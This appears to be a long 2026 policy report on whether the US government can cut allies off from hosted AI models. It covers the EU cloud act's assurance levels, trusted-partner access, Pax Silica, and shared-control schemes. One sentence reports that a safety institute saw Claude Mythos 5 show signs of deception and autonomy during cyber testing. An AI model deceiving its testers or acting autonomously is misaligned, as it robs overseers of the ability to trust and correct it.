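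Email was not the only service affected. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Propp, 2026) describes how sanctioned court officials lost the use of Visa, Mastercard, Amazon, Airbnb and Booking.com. Booking.com is based in Amsterdam, but its parent company is American.

Sometimes proposing a cutoff is enough. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed cutting the Swiss bank MBaer off from the American financial system. The next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation, and the Treasury never made the measure final.

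### Four levels of assurance

The Cloud and AI Development Act would use government purchasing to reduce this exposure. It would sort cloud services, including AI delivered through the cloud, into four assurance levels. Public bodies would have to buy at least level 1. National governments would assess which of their activities are so sensitive for public order that they need a higher level.

The table combines the criteria for each level in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) with the Commission's estimates, as reported by Propp, of how many public contracts would fall under that level. Each level adds criteria to those of the level before.

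| Level | Main requirements | Share of contracts | Position of an American-owned provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company established in the EU, with servers and customer data there | About 70% | Can mostly qualify through a European subsidiary |
| 2 | Staff in the EU, an outside audit, and measures that prevent foreign governments from reading data or disrupting service | 20% | Must show that American orders cannot affect the service |
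| 3 | No foreign control of the provider, and staff who are EU citizens | Under 10% | Excluded unless the Commission recognises the United States |
| 4 | No foreign control over how the software develops, and the highest cybersecurity certificate | About 1% | Excluded |

Level 2 appears to respond to the court case. A foreign-owned provider must show that its parent cannot make it comply with another country's sanctions, embargoes or equivalent measures, unless European or national law accepts them as legitimate. An American-owned provider would struggle to show this, because its parent must obey American law. Even level 1 could cause difficulty, because a foreign-owned provider must guarantee that its home country does not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. Propp thinks some American reporting rules may conflict with this.

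A national border agency might want a model to translate and summarise case files. At level 1, an American developer could serve it from Frankfurt through an Irish subsidiary. At level 2, the developer would have to show that no American order could interrupt the service, which would be hard to argue after June 2026. At level 3, the agency would need a European-owned provider. That provider could still use an American company's software if it audited the security-relevant code, blocked features that allowed remote disruption and had a plan for replacing the software. Level 4 would not allow this. It might also exclude a Chinese open-weight model such as Kimi, since its developer, Moonshot, decides what goes into the next version, although a European company that maintained its own version would have a better case.

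The act has two exceptions that could matter a great deal for AI. One lets a public body use a provider below the required level if no adequate alternative exists. In 2023, French courts and the national data protection authority accepted that only Microsoft could run the country's health data platform, though France has since decided to move it to a French provider. An agency that needs the best available model could make a similar argument, because no European company sells one.

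The other exception would let the Commission recognise a foreign country, so that companies controlled by that country could reach level 3. The country must protect personal data adequately, must not compel providers to give it certain other data, and must not compel them, through sanctions or other means, to degrade or interrupt service. The United States meets the condition on personal data, but the Khan sanctions and the June order make it hard to argue that it meets the condition on interruptions.

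### Who gains, and where the act stands

Critics disagree about whether the act goes too far. Technology associations from the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia have asked European governments to make it more open to trading partners. Warso and Irion (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help Europe build its own services.

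The Commission's estimates support Warso and Irion. OVHcloud, a French provider, says it needs 15% of public purchasing closed to foreign competitors to reach a competitive size. Levels 3 and 4 together would cover at most about 11% of contracts, although those contracts may be larger than average. The remaining 89% would in principle stay open to American companies, though this is uncertain for level 2.

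European ownership is also an imperfect defence. OVH complies with the CLOUD Act, and Canadian prosecutors have ordered it to supply data in a criminal case. The European act's criteria leave out hardware, so a European-owned data centre filled with American chips could reach level 4. The American government could not switch those chips off, but it could block deliveries of new ones.

The act is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, have an equal say in it. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in November that members of Parliament wanted the act to give Europe more control over essential technologies. The two members leading Parliament's work would close loopholes and strengthen the audits, according to Cattan (2026), in *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First'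 Toward 'People First'*. They would also treat private companies more like public bodies. The Commission is more cautious about this, but its draft would let it extend the risk assessments later without a new law, as Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) explains. The Council has prepared its own amendments.

### Sovereign clouds, stored code and customer-held keys

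American providers have responded with "sovereign clouds", services designed to give foreign governments less reason to fear American control. EU residents operate Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which Amazon governs separately from its other regions. Microsoft has promised European oversight and says it will challenge any order to suspend its European operations. Google offers one that customers can disconnect completely from outside networks.

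None of these arrangements overrides a lawful American order, but Chavez thinks they can slow a cut-off, make it harder to hide and give the customer grounds to contest it. A few days' delay may be valuable to a hospital, but mainly if it has a replacement ready. The disconnected cloud probably offers the most protection, since no remote command can reach it. It should keep working after an order, but without updates or support.

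Microsoft also keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if the company had to stop service. This resembles escrow, in which a third party holds something and releases it when an agreed event occurs. The partners would need engineers who understood the code and enough machines to run it, and they would have to fix new security flaws themselves. For a hosted AI model, they would also need the weights. Putting the weights in escrow would give Europe the power to keep the model running, but a developer worried about theft would probably refuse.

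Encryption helps against demands for data. If the customer holds the only key to its stored files, a provider ordered to hand them over can supply only scrambled text. However, a model needs readable input, so the hospital's notes must be decrypted somewhere while the model summarises them. Confidential computing reduces this weakness by processing data in a protected part of the chip that the operator cannot inspect. Chavez considers it promising for inference but incomplete, particularly for large-scale training. Encryption also generally leaves metadata exposed, such as who used the service and when.

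Customer-held keys let a customer lock the provider out of the customer's data, but the keys don't prevent a cut-off, because the provider can still turn off the servers.

A provider may also limit a service without any government order, as SpaceX did when it restricted Ukraine's use of Starlink, the company's satellite network. Contracts can help, for example by guaranteeing notice and a right to move to a competitor. They fail only when the law requires the company to break them.

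### The switch Europe already has

Europe has had a switch of its own since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act against general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate a model, require its developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. The Next Web reported a maximum fine of 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

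If the Commission restricted a hosted model, the developer could comply by refusing European customers. That would not stop an attacker elsewhere, and neither would a British order. The fine gives the Commission more influence over a large American company than Britain has, and a developer might repair a model everywhere to keep its European sales. The Commission's power is weaker against an open-weight model that Europeans have already downloaded.

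The AI Act cannot make a company supply a model. If Washington ordered another withdrawal, the Commission's power to restrict models could not restore access. The Commission's memorandum on the cloud act acknowledges that the AI Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty". In terms of the voting rule described earlier, an American model stays available in Europe only if both Washington and the EU allow it. Strict enforcement of the AI Act could reduce Europe's access further, since developers already delay or withhold some releases there.

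Europeans also use powers that they dislike the United States having. Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland and Spain can all compel companies to produce evidence held abroad. Propp adds that EU sanctions have at least once led an American cloud provider to suspend service to an organisation outside the EU.

### A reserve of good-enough models

Building a complete European alternative, from chips to software, could cost an estimated $300 billion and take ten years. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, consider this unaffordable. They argue that Europe should instead have "AI latency", the ability to produce a good-enough model in a crisis without competing at the frontier all the time. They compare this to Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but has the plutonium, industry and expertise to build them fairly quickly.

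A group of willing countries would start without waiting for all of Europe to agree. Each would need a national centre of expertise, such as the AI company Mistral in France or an enlarged AI Security Institute in Britain. A permanent laboratory would learn to distil and adapt open-weight models, as Singapore has done with its SEA-LION programme. The countries would share computing power and datasets, and train people in every stage of building a model. Their governments would buy some open-source systems and practise switching between suppliers, so that they would not be doing it for the first time in an emergency.

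They would also have to agree in advance on what counts as an emergency. Ward-Jackson and McBride suggest counting sudden export restrictions or the loss of API access in critical sectors, and they want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all.

The June order is a useful test of the proposal. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and training a large model takes weeks or months, so a crash programme would not have finished in time. A spare model already installed would have helped from the first day. Most customers did not need a European one, since Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products stayed available. Building a new model makes sense only if a cut-off lasts much longer or covers several companies.

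Open-weight models have improved since the proposal appeared in May. A European government could now keep Kimi K3.1 Pro as a reserve that no foreign power can withdraw. Running it for a country's hospitals would still take a lot of computing power, which Europe lacks. The Commission hopes to triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The reserve would go out of date if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. Europe would also have to add safeguards that those models lack.

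The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker on deterrence. Japan's neighbours might hesitate to threaten it because they do not want to push it into building a bomb, but the United States would have little to fear from a European copy of an older model. The reserve would therefore discourage coercion only by making it less effective.

### Would Washington coerce its allies?

Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks that European fears are overblown. Reiners sees the June order as a hasty response to an alleged jailbreak, in which officials used export controls because they had no other tool. Reiners adds that the White House could coerce its allies without ordering some of America's most successful companies to stop selling. Tech Policy Press' *Washington Could Activate a Kill Switch to Terminate European Access* also considers a deliberate shutdown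 of Europe possible but remote. Trade and investment between the US and Europe came to €1.6 trillion in 2023, and even a hint of a shutdown could drive customers away from American technology.

The record of the June order mostly supports Reiners. The order covered all foreigners, and officials said they issued it because of the jailbreak, Chinese access and their own unprepared systems. There is no public evidence that they demanded anything from Europe, and they lifted the order in less than three weeks.

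Other episodes are harder to explain as accidents. The administration sanctioned Khan for the court's decisions. In March 2025 it cut off weapons deliveries and intelligence-sharing to Ukraine, and restored them about a week later, when Ukraine accepted a proposed ceasefire. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* traces some of Europe's fear to the Ukraine cutoff, which set off rumours that Washington could disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to allies.

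These cases suggest that Reiners is right about a shutdown of the whole continent but too relaxed about smaller ones. American companies would lose a great deal of money if all of Europe were cut off, but almost none if the target were a single prosecutor, court or bank, and the Khan case shows that the administration will go after such a target. A European institution whose work angers Washington therefore has more reason to worry than an ordinary business.

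A hospital that loses its model because of a clumsy order is no better off than one that loses it because of a threat, so intent also matters less to customers than to diplomats. Reiners acknowledges that Washington has done little to reassure anyone. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went there in June to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. His main request was guaranteed access to chips and models, but he didn't get even an informal promise.

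Commerce lifted its controls on both Anthropic models at the end of June, so Reiners goes too far in writing that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since that month. But foreigners have often waited longer than Americans for access since then. Anthropic's partners abroad got Mythos 5 back later than American ones, and the administration for a time kept foreign testing bodies away from the latest models.

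The United States has given up one comparable power over its allies' technology. In 2000 it stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal, and in 2007 it committed to building future GPS satellites without the ability to do so, which meant users would no longer have to rely only on a promise. Developers of hosted models cannot offer the same assurance while they need to be able to ban attackers, and Lieu's bill would require the largest developers to keep a switch.

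## The offer of trusted-partner access to allies

If Washington intends to keep the switch, it can offer allies something in return. The usual proposal is to treat some foreign governments, agencies and companies as trusted partners and give them a restricted model on agreed conditions. In exchange for a tool to defend their networks, they would cooperate with the United States on security and supply chains. Anthropic was already running such a programme before the June order. Allied governments have since tried, mostly without success, to get a promise that this access will last.

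### Who got Mythos, and when

Project Glasswing began in early April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. On 2 June it extended the programme to roughly 150 more, in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company looked for organisations where a compromise of their software would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and suppliers of software that governments use. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list of the countries, which includes seven EU members, Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Switzerland.

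European institutions were also supposed to join. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would be the first EU agency in the programme. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that ENISA and NATO had both received access. That seems to have been premature, at least for ENISA, since new partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model, and the European Commission was still negotiating for access a month later.

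The June order came ten days after the expansion. It covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released to selected partners on 9 June, so European organisations that already had the model lost it after three days. ENISA apparently did not have it yet and lost only the prospect of access. Partners using the older Mythos Preview should have kept their access, since Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) told customers that the order did not affect its other models.

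About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing in early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Lutnick's letter of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". The first of these were all American, and Anthropic was still arranging for its international partners to regain access when the controls ended.

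An EU spokesman confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported. The first partners had received the model three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The delay used up most of the advantage that early access gives a defender. An organisation that had Mythos 5 from the first day could spend 148 days fixing flaws before attackers could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with comparable hacking ability, while ENISA had about 55 days.

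OpenAI partly filled the gap. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Commission officials were still pressing for Mythos after OpenAI had let them use one of its models. By the start of July, they were using GPT-5.5-Cyber. Having two suppliers protects an ally when one company is slow or unwilling, but less so when the US government wants to limit access, since it had also persuaded OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first.

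It was also unclear who decided whether a Glasswing partner was trusted. Anthropic wrote that the June expansion followed weeks of close collaboration with the US government, but officials still had one of the new partners, SK Telecom, removed. A foreign partner therefore had to satisfy both Anthropic and the US government, and only Anthropic had published anything about its criteria.

### What was said at Evian and Ankara

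The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) wealthy democracies met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were offline. Most of what is known about the trusted-partner talks there comes from three unnamed diplomats who spoke to Reuters, in a story carried by Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). One said that representatives of several countries discussed wider access with American officials, mainly Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. Another said that the trusted partners could be countries or companies. The allies mainly argued that better models would help them build defences against rivals such as China. A White House official said only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies".

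These accounts describe a conversation, and The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* stresses that it was exploratory and that the leaders ratified nothing.

Asked on the record whether G7 countries had requested access to Anthropic's models, French president Emmanuel Macron said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. Newsday (2026) reports that Macron welcomed American recognition of the models' dangers but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction. He wanted the countries' security agencies to start by cooperating directly, and promised more money for French AI in case that failed. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an international forum to set testing standards.

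None of this appeared in the summit's nine formal declarations. According to Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026), the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to keep discussing AI's risks and opportunities, but did not address general safeguards for AI or countries' control over the foreign technology they use. France had planned the agenda to avoid subjects the Americans would not engage on. The omission is therefore weak evidence of what Washington thought of a trusted-partner scheme, because nobody made it accept or reject one.

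Before NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, an official told Politico that the closing statement would mention AI and cybersecurity only briefly. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*, which draws on Politico's report, quotes Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, a former head of cyber policy at NATO, as saying that allies avoid formally discussing subjects they disagree on. Tiirmaa-Klaar expected them to talk on the sidelines instead. The State Department's cyber bureau, which was being reorganised, planned to send nobody. Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend, partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access.

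Since then foreigners have gained access case by case, as ENISA did. Chavez notes that after Evian, EU officials repeated the request for a trusted-partner channel. This suggests that in the near term they want dependable access to American models more than independence from them, whatever they say about sovereignty.

### What Europe got for joining Pax Silica

In return, the EU could offer its participation in Pax Silica. This American-led initiative aims to build supply chains for AI that do not depend on China, covering chips, critical minerals, energy and data centres. The EU signed up in late June, while the order against Anthropic was still in force. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* counts 23 other countries as members and describes the founding text as a declaration of intent, with no binding obligations.

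Some EU governments needed persuading first. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reported that the Commission gave them guarantees about how the initiative would be run and their role in it. Reiners writes that France dropped its objections after the EU received informal guarantees that it would not have to copy American export controls on chip technology. These guarantees mattered because ASML, a Dutch company, makes essential equipment for manufacturing advanced chips.

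Washington assured the EU that it would not impose certain requirements, but it did not guarantee access to chips and models, which was the EU's chief request. The EU may have had little bargaining power left by then, since governments had begun approving membership in early June, before the order showed how much such a guarantee might be worth.

The United States has since asked for more. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, describes a draft letter from August that would tell the 35 signatories of either Pax Silica or a related American statement that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. In November the United States proposed turning the initiative into a wider economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to the proposal's vague definitions, its language about superintelligence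 and the risk to their freedom to regulate.

Nine partners signed a declaration with the United States that month, far fewer than had joined Pax Silica. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* says the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund and asks where the money will come from.

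### The "ironclad" promise to the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) got a firmer promise than the EU, but its promise covers chips. The arrangement started in 2024, when Microsoft and the Emirati AI company G42 agreed on rules for how G42 would handle American technology. The two governments later made their own agreement, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. As Chavez describes it, the UAE accepts security standards, audits and joint oversight, mostly to stop American technology from reaching others. In return, the Trump administration has promised that the UAE will keep getting American chips as long as it complies. After the partnership's first working group met in spring 2026, officials called this promise "ironclad".

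The bargain works fairly well for chips because both sides can check it. American auditors can count the machines in an Emirati data centre, and the Emiratis know whether the next shipment has arrived. If the United States stopped shipments, the damage would also be gradual, because the chips already installed would keep running. A customer who relies on a hosted model, however, has nothing that would keep working after a cut-off.

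The chip promise did not protect the UAE in June, when Emirati users lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 along with everyone else. Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, has asked for trusted partners to help shape the controls. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), Sharaf argues that partners and the United States would then apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". Chavez calls the promise a supply assurance for a favoured buyer, but thinks the same structure could be used for wider guarantees.

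### Chavez's rules for a cut-off

Only the government could give those guarantees. Under Chavez's proposal, Washington would keep the switch but say in advance when and how it would use it. The limits on its use would cover allies and trusted partners for as long as they kept their own security commitments. The limits would focus on systems the public depends on, such as hospitals and critical infrastructure, and leave out most ordinary accounts.

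The permitted grounds would be evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, stealing model weights, prohibited military or intelligence use, a serious security breach, and "similar damaging actions". Under existing rules, the government can revoke an export licence in whole or in part without notice.

Suppose a contractor for a Dutch hospital group resells the group's access to an American model, and some of the buyers work for a banned Chinese laboratory. Under Chavez's rules, the US government would first notify the Dutch side, name the law it was acting under and give the Dutch a chance to fix the problem. Naming the law prevents officials from presenting their own decision as a company's enforcement of its terms of service. If the hospital group closed the contractor's account, the matter would end. If it did nothing, the government would try lesser measures first, such as slowing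 the service or supervising a handover to another provider. A full cut-off would come last, and even then the system that doctors used to treat patients would keep running.

An emergency track would let officials move faster, but only in narrowly defined cases. A separate rule would cover restrictions aimed at a model's abilities rather than a customer's conduct. The government would have to justify the breadth of such a restriction and choose the narrowest one that addressed its concern, if possible by limiting particular uses, institutions or users.

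At least on the public evidence, the June order would have failed that last rule because the government had narrower options. But officials would probably have claimed an emergency, so the protection depends heavily on how narrowly the rules define an emergency and on who checks the claim. Chavez names no court or panel to hear an ally's complaint about a cut-off. The phrase "similar damaging actions" is also vague enough to weaken the list of grounds.

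The protection for essential services is the hardest part to reconcile with non-proliferation. If criminals stole the hospital group's credentials, a rule against disconnecting the group could keep the thieves connected too. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping only the medical functions running and blocking requests about hacking, which doctors do not need, but it would have to build that separation before an emergency.

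Chavez would test the terms in the American AI Exports Program, through which the US government gives diplomatic and financial support to packages of American technology sold abroad. Each deal would bind the provider as well as the government. The provider would have to offer customer-held encryption keys, access logs, continuity plans and a way to switch to a competitor. The program could start with a few European projects, and the results might give the Commission grounds to admit American firms to the higher levels of its proposed cloud rules. If the terms worked, Congress would eventually write them into law, so that the limits on the government's power would not depend on a promise that could lapse.

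### What the promise is worth

The table sets out what each party contributes to the bargain as it stands, and how easily it can stop.

| Party | What it gives | What it can withdraw, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Permission for companies to serve foreign partners, and chip exports | Permission to use a hosted model, within hours; future chip shipments, more slowly |
| Developer | Access to the model | One partner's account, almost at once |
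| Ally | Security checks, cooperation on supply chains and, if Washington insists, distance from China's AI framework | Future cooperation and purchases, over months or years |

The United States can withdraw access to a model much faster than an ally can withdraw what it gives in return. An ally could retaliate by leaving Pax Silica or buying from another supplier, but neither would restore its access that week. Macron warned at Evian that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access off like a light. That is a real risk, but the loss would come gradually as customers reacted.

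An ally therefore has to decide whether a promise is good enough for it to stop paying for alternatives. Let *p* be the chance of a cut-off in a given year, *d* its length in days, *c* the loss per day and *S* the yearly cost of a standby model that would prevent the loss. The standby is worth having if *p* × *d* × *c* exceeds *S*. Suppose losing a model would cost a country's public services €10 million a day, and a standby costs €40 million a year. A cut-off of 19 days, as long as Fable 5's absence, would cost €190 million, so the standby is worth having if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 21%. If the cut-off lasted 90 days, as long as ENISA waited for Mythos 5 after the order, the threshold would fall below 5%.

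A credible American promise would lower *p*. If it lowered an ally's estimate of the chance of a 19-day cut-off from 30% to 10%, the standby would no longer be worth its price. But an ally without a standby is easier to threaten, so giving it up might bring back some of the risk that the promise removed.

A promise that depends on executive discretion is unlikely to lower *p* that far. Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI required leading developers to share their safety tests with the government, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two models offline, ten days after Trump had made such testing voluntary. Neither policy was a promise to an ally, but both cases show how quickly policy can change when the change needs only a president's signature or a department's letter.

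Chavez answers that breaking a promise harms a government that has made it publicly and often. If the US went back on its "ironclad" commitment to the UAE without a compelling reason, other buyers would doubt American assurances, and officials presumably know that. This is a fair argument for making promises publicly rather than privately, and a public promise would have been better than the informal assurances that the EU got about export controls. The argument is less convincing in a crisis, because officials who believe that a model is dangerous will think they have a compelling reason to break the promise.

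A statute would be harder to undo, but Congress would almost certainly include an exception for emergencies, and an ally would need a way to challenge the president's use of that exception. A law with a narrow exception and a quick review could still be very useful to a hospital or a water company, because most of the cut-offs they have reason to fear would not be responses to genuine emergencies.

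Allies are accepting access where they can get it while building alternatives. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments would join Pax Silica, work with American companies where possible and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells one of the alternatives, but governments' behaviour fits this description. The EU and Canada are seeking a closer partnership, partly to strengthen their bargaining position, according to Reiners. *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open* (Ballesteros and Lundblad, 2026) argues that Europe's future choices depend on the capacities it builds now. Chinese models are another alternative. GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best of them can do most of what Fable 5 does.

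The history of satellite navigation suggests that a late promise will persuade few allies. Europe was already building Galileo, its own satellite navigation system, when Washington made its strongest commitment to keep civilian GPS open, and Europe continued anyway. Chavez concludes that an assurance would achieve more now, while the EU's rules are still drafts and its largest investments still plans.

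## Proposals for allies to share control of the switch

Even a firm promise of access leaves the switch under American control. A more ambitious bargain would give allied governments some authority over a hosted model in return for tightening security, helping with testing or giving up competing projects. No one seems to have published a plan to do this for the models now on sale. The closest plans concern a future joint laboratory, the supply of chips, or a ban on the most dangerous kinds of development.

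*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on AI's threat to human survival, describes the basic trade, in which two laboratories give each other some control over how they use their AI systems. A laboratory might agree to this if it fears that the other will take risks with a new system. In the simplest version, a computer will not run a program until several people have entered their passwords. The trade works best when each side has something the other wants to control. Most American allies have no leading model, so they would have to offer chip-making equipment, money, talent or a promise not to build a rival.

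### A joint laboratory with nine founders

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, comes closest to giving allies a switch of their own. Forethought presents the plan as unfinished. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do almost all economically useful work more cheaply than people. It models the project on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and other countries set up in 1964.

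The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop training the most advanced models outside the project, which would hire companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI to build its systems. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The United States alone, or any four founders together, could therefore block a major decision.

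Votes would mean little if the American government seized the project's computers. To guard against this, half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Forethought does not say whether one founder could use a switch alone, but a switch that needed American consent would not protect against an American takeover.

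The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them without six of the nine. One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing, which splits the key to an encrypted file. If two founders were enough, the key would be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each founder would get one point on the line. Any two points determine the line, but a single point is compatible with every possible key. For a threshold of six, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

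This protection largely ends when the founders decrypt the weights. The chips need readable weights to run the model, so whoever controls the servers might copy the weights or refuse to stop running the model. The kill switches are meant to prevent this, but in the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought admits that the United States might not accept them. It suggests a milder arrangement in which each founder owns a share of the chips and can destroy only its own. A country with 5% of the chips could then cut the project's computing power by 5%, but could not shut the project down.

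The United States would probably be more reluctant to share control of the switch for a product already on sale. Reiners thinks Washington wants its allies to stay loyal to American technology while keeping the right to exploit their dependence. A shared switch would limit its freedom to do so.

### Plans based on chips, computing and restraint

Other plans focus less on a switch than on who may obtain the means to build advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency to check how countries regulate the training of leading models. Countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies would also carry out their largest training runs jointly, in partnership with companies.

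LawAI published a similar framework, Chips for Peace, in which member countries would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undercutting these commitments. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is much stricter. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

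Some advocates of pooled computing propose that member states move most of their advanced chips to a few monitored sites. About 30% of the states, acting together, could switch a site off. The low threshold is meant to prevent a group of governments from shielding a dangerous project. Individual states would keep military strikes as a last resort.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, members of a working group at Uppsala University, propose in *Access is Not Safety* that middle-sized countries build their own models together. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, while others could contribute chips or data. The partners would have guaranteed access to the results.

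| Plan | Who could stop a model | What members give | What they get | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Apparently any founder, at the data centres | Money, and an end to leading training runs outside the project | Votes, profits and the right to buy advanced chips | Kill switches; no AI trade with countries that refuse the terms |
| Belfield | National regulators | Regulation and outside monitoring | Advanced chips and a place in joint development | Refusing chip exports |
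| Chips for Peace | National regulators | Regulation and shared benefits | Access to chips and data centres | Export controls on chips and cloud computing |
| Draft treaty linked to MIRI | Treaty members | A halt to work on superintelligence | Supervised access to technology that outsiders cannot have | Dispute resolution, then "protective actions" |
| Pooled computing | About 30% of members | Most of their advanced computing | Use of jointly developed models | Gradual loss of access, the off-switch, then force |
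| Uppsala partnership | The partners, for their own models | Chips, energy, talent and data | Guaranteed access and a say in training | Left to the partners' agreement |

The chip-based plans give some allies bargaining power. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Some of those companies in the AI supply chain are Dutch, Japanese or Korean. But refusing to supply chips affects future models much more than those already in service, so it works too slowly to stop an attack.

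An international agency would still depend on the exporting countries to punish violations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that countries report the computing power used in training, the size of each model, its safety tests and any limits on its use. Suspicious computing patterns or missing reports would trigger closer inspection. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual model for such schemes, inspects with governments' consent and has no power of its own to compel them. An AI agency would face similar limits.

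The Uppsala plan would make its members less dependent on the United States but would not give them a vote over American models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that a country that only has access to a model has no say in how it is trained. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute saw Claude Mythos 5 show signs of deception and autonomy during cyber testing. Partners who trained their own model could decide how to prevent such behaviour, though they might also make mistakes.

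Cost is the main obstacle. Europe has about a tenth of America's AI computing power, and *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites projections that each leading model will cost $1–3 billion by late 2027. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) recommends that countries facing these limits share the early, general stage of training and then specialise in reliable tools for high-value industries.

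The partnership also depends on distributed training, which spreads one training run across several sites. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated the newest techniques at the largest scale. If these techniques work at that scale, they could undermine the chip-based plans. Belfield warns that those plans would become much less attractive if developers no longer needed huge, visible data centres.

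### Dual keys and permissive action links

The United States has shared control of a dangerous technology with allies before. From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted sixty American Thor missiles under a dual-key arrangement. British crews operated the missiles, while American officers kept custody of the nuclear warheads. A launch required a British key and an American key, so either country could prevent it.

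A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents it from being armed until someone enters the correct code. Some versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because officials worried that allied troops or a rogue officer might use the weapons without permission. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites the locks as a precedent for a "start switch" that would require several parties to approve very large training runs.

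The comparison works less well for a model already in service. Requiring two keys makes a missile launch less likely, but a hosted model normally runs all the time, so requiring two keys to stop it makes a dangerous model more likely to stay on. The closest equivalent to the Thor arrangement would be a model that needed both governments' continuing consent to run. Either government could then shut it down but neither could keep it running alone, just as Britain could prevent a Thor launch but could not order one.

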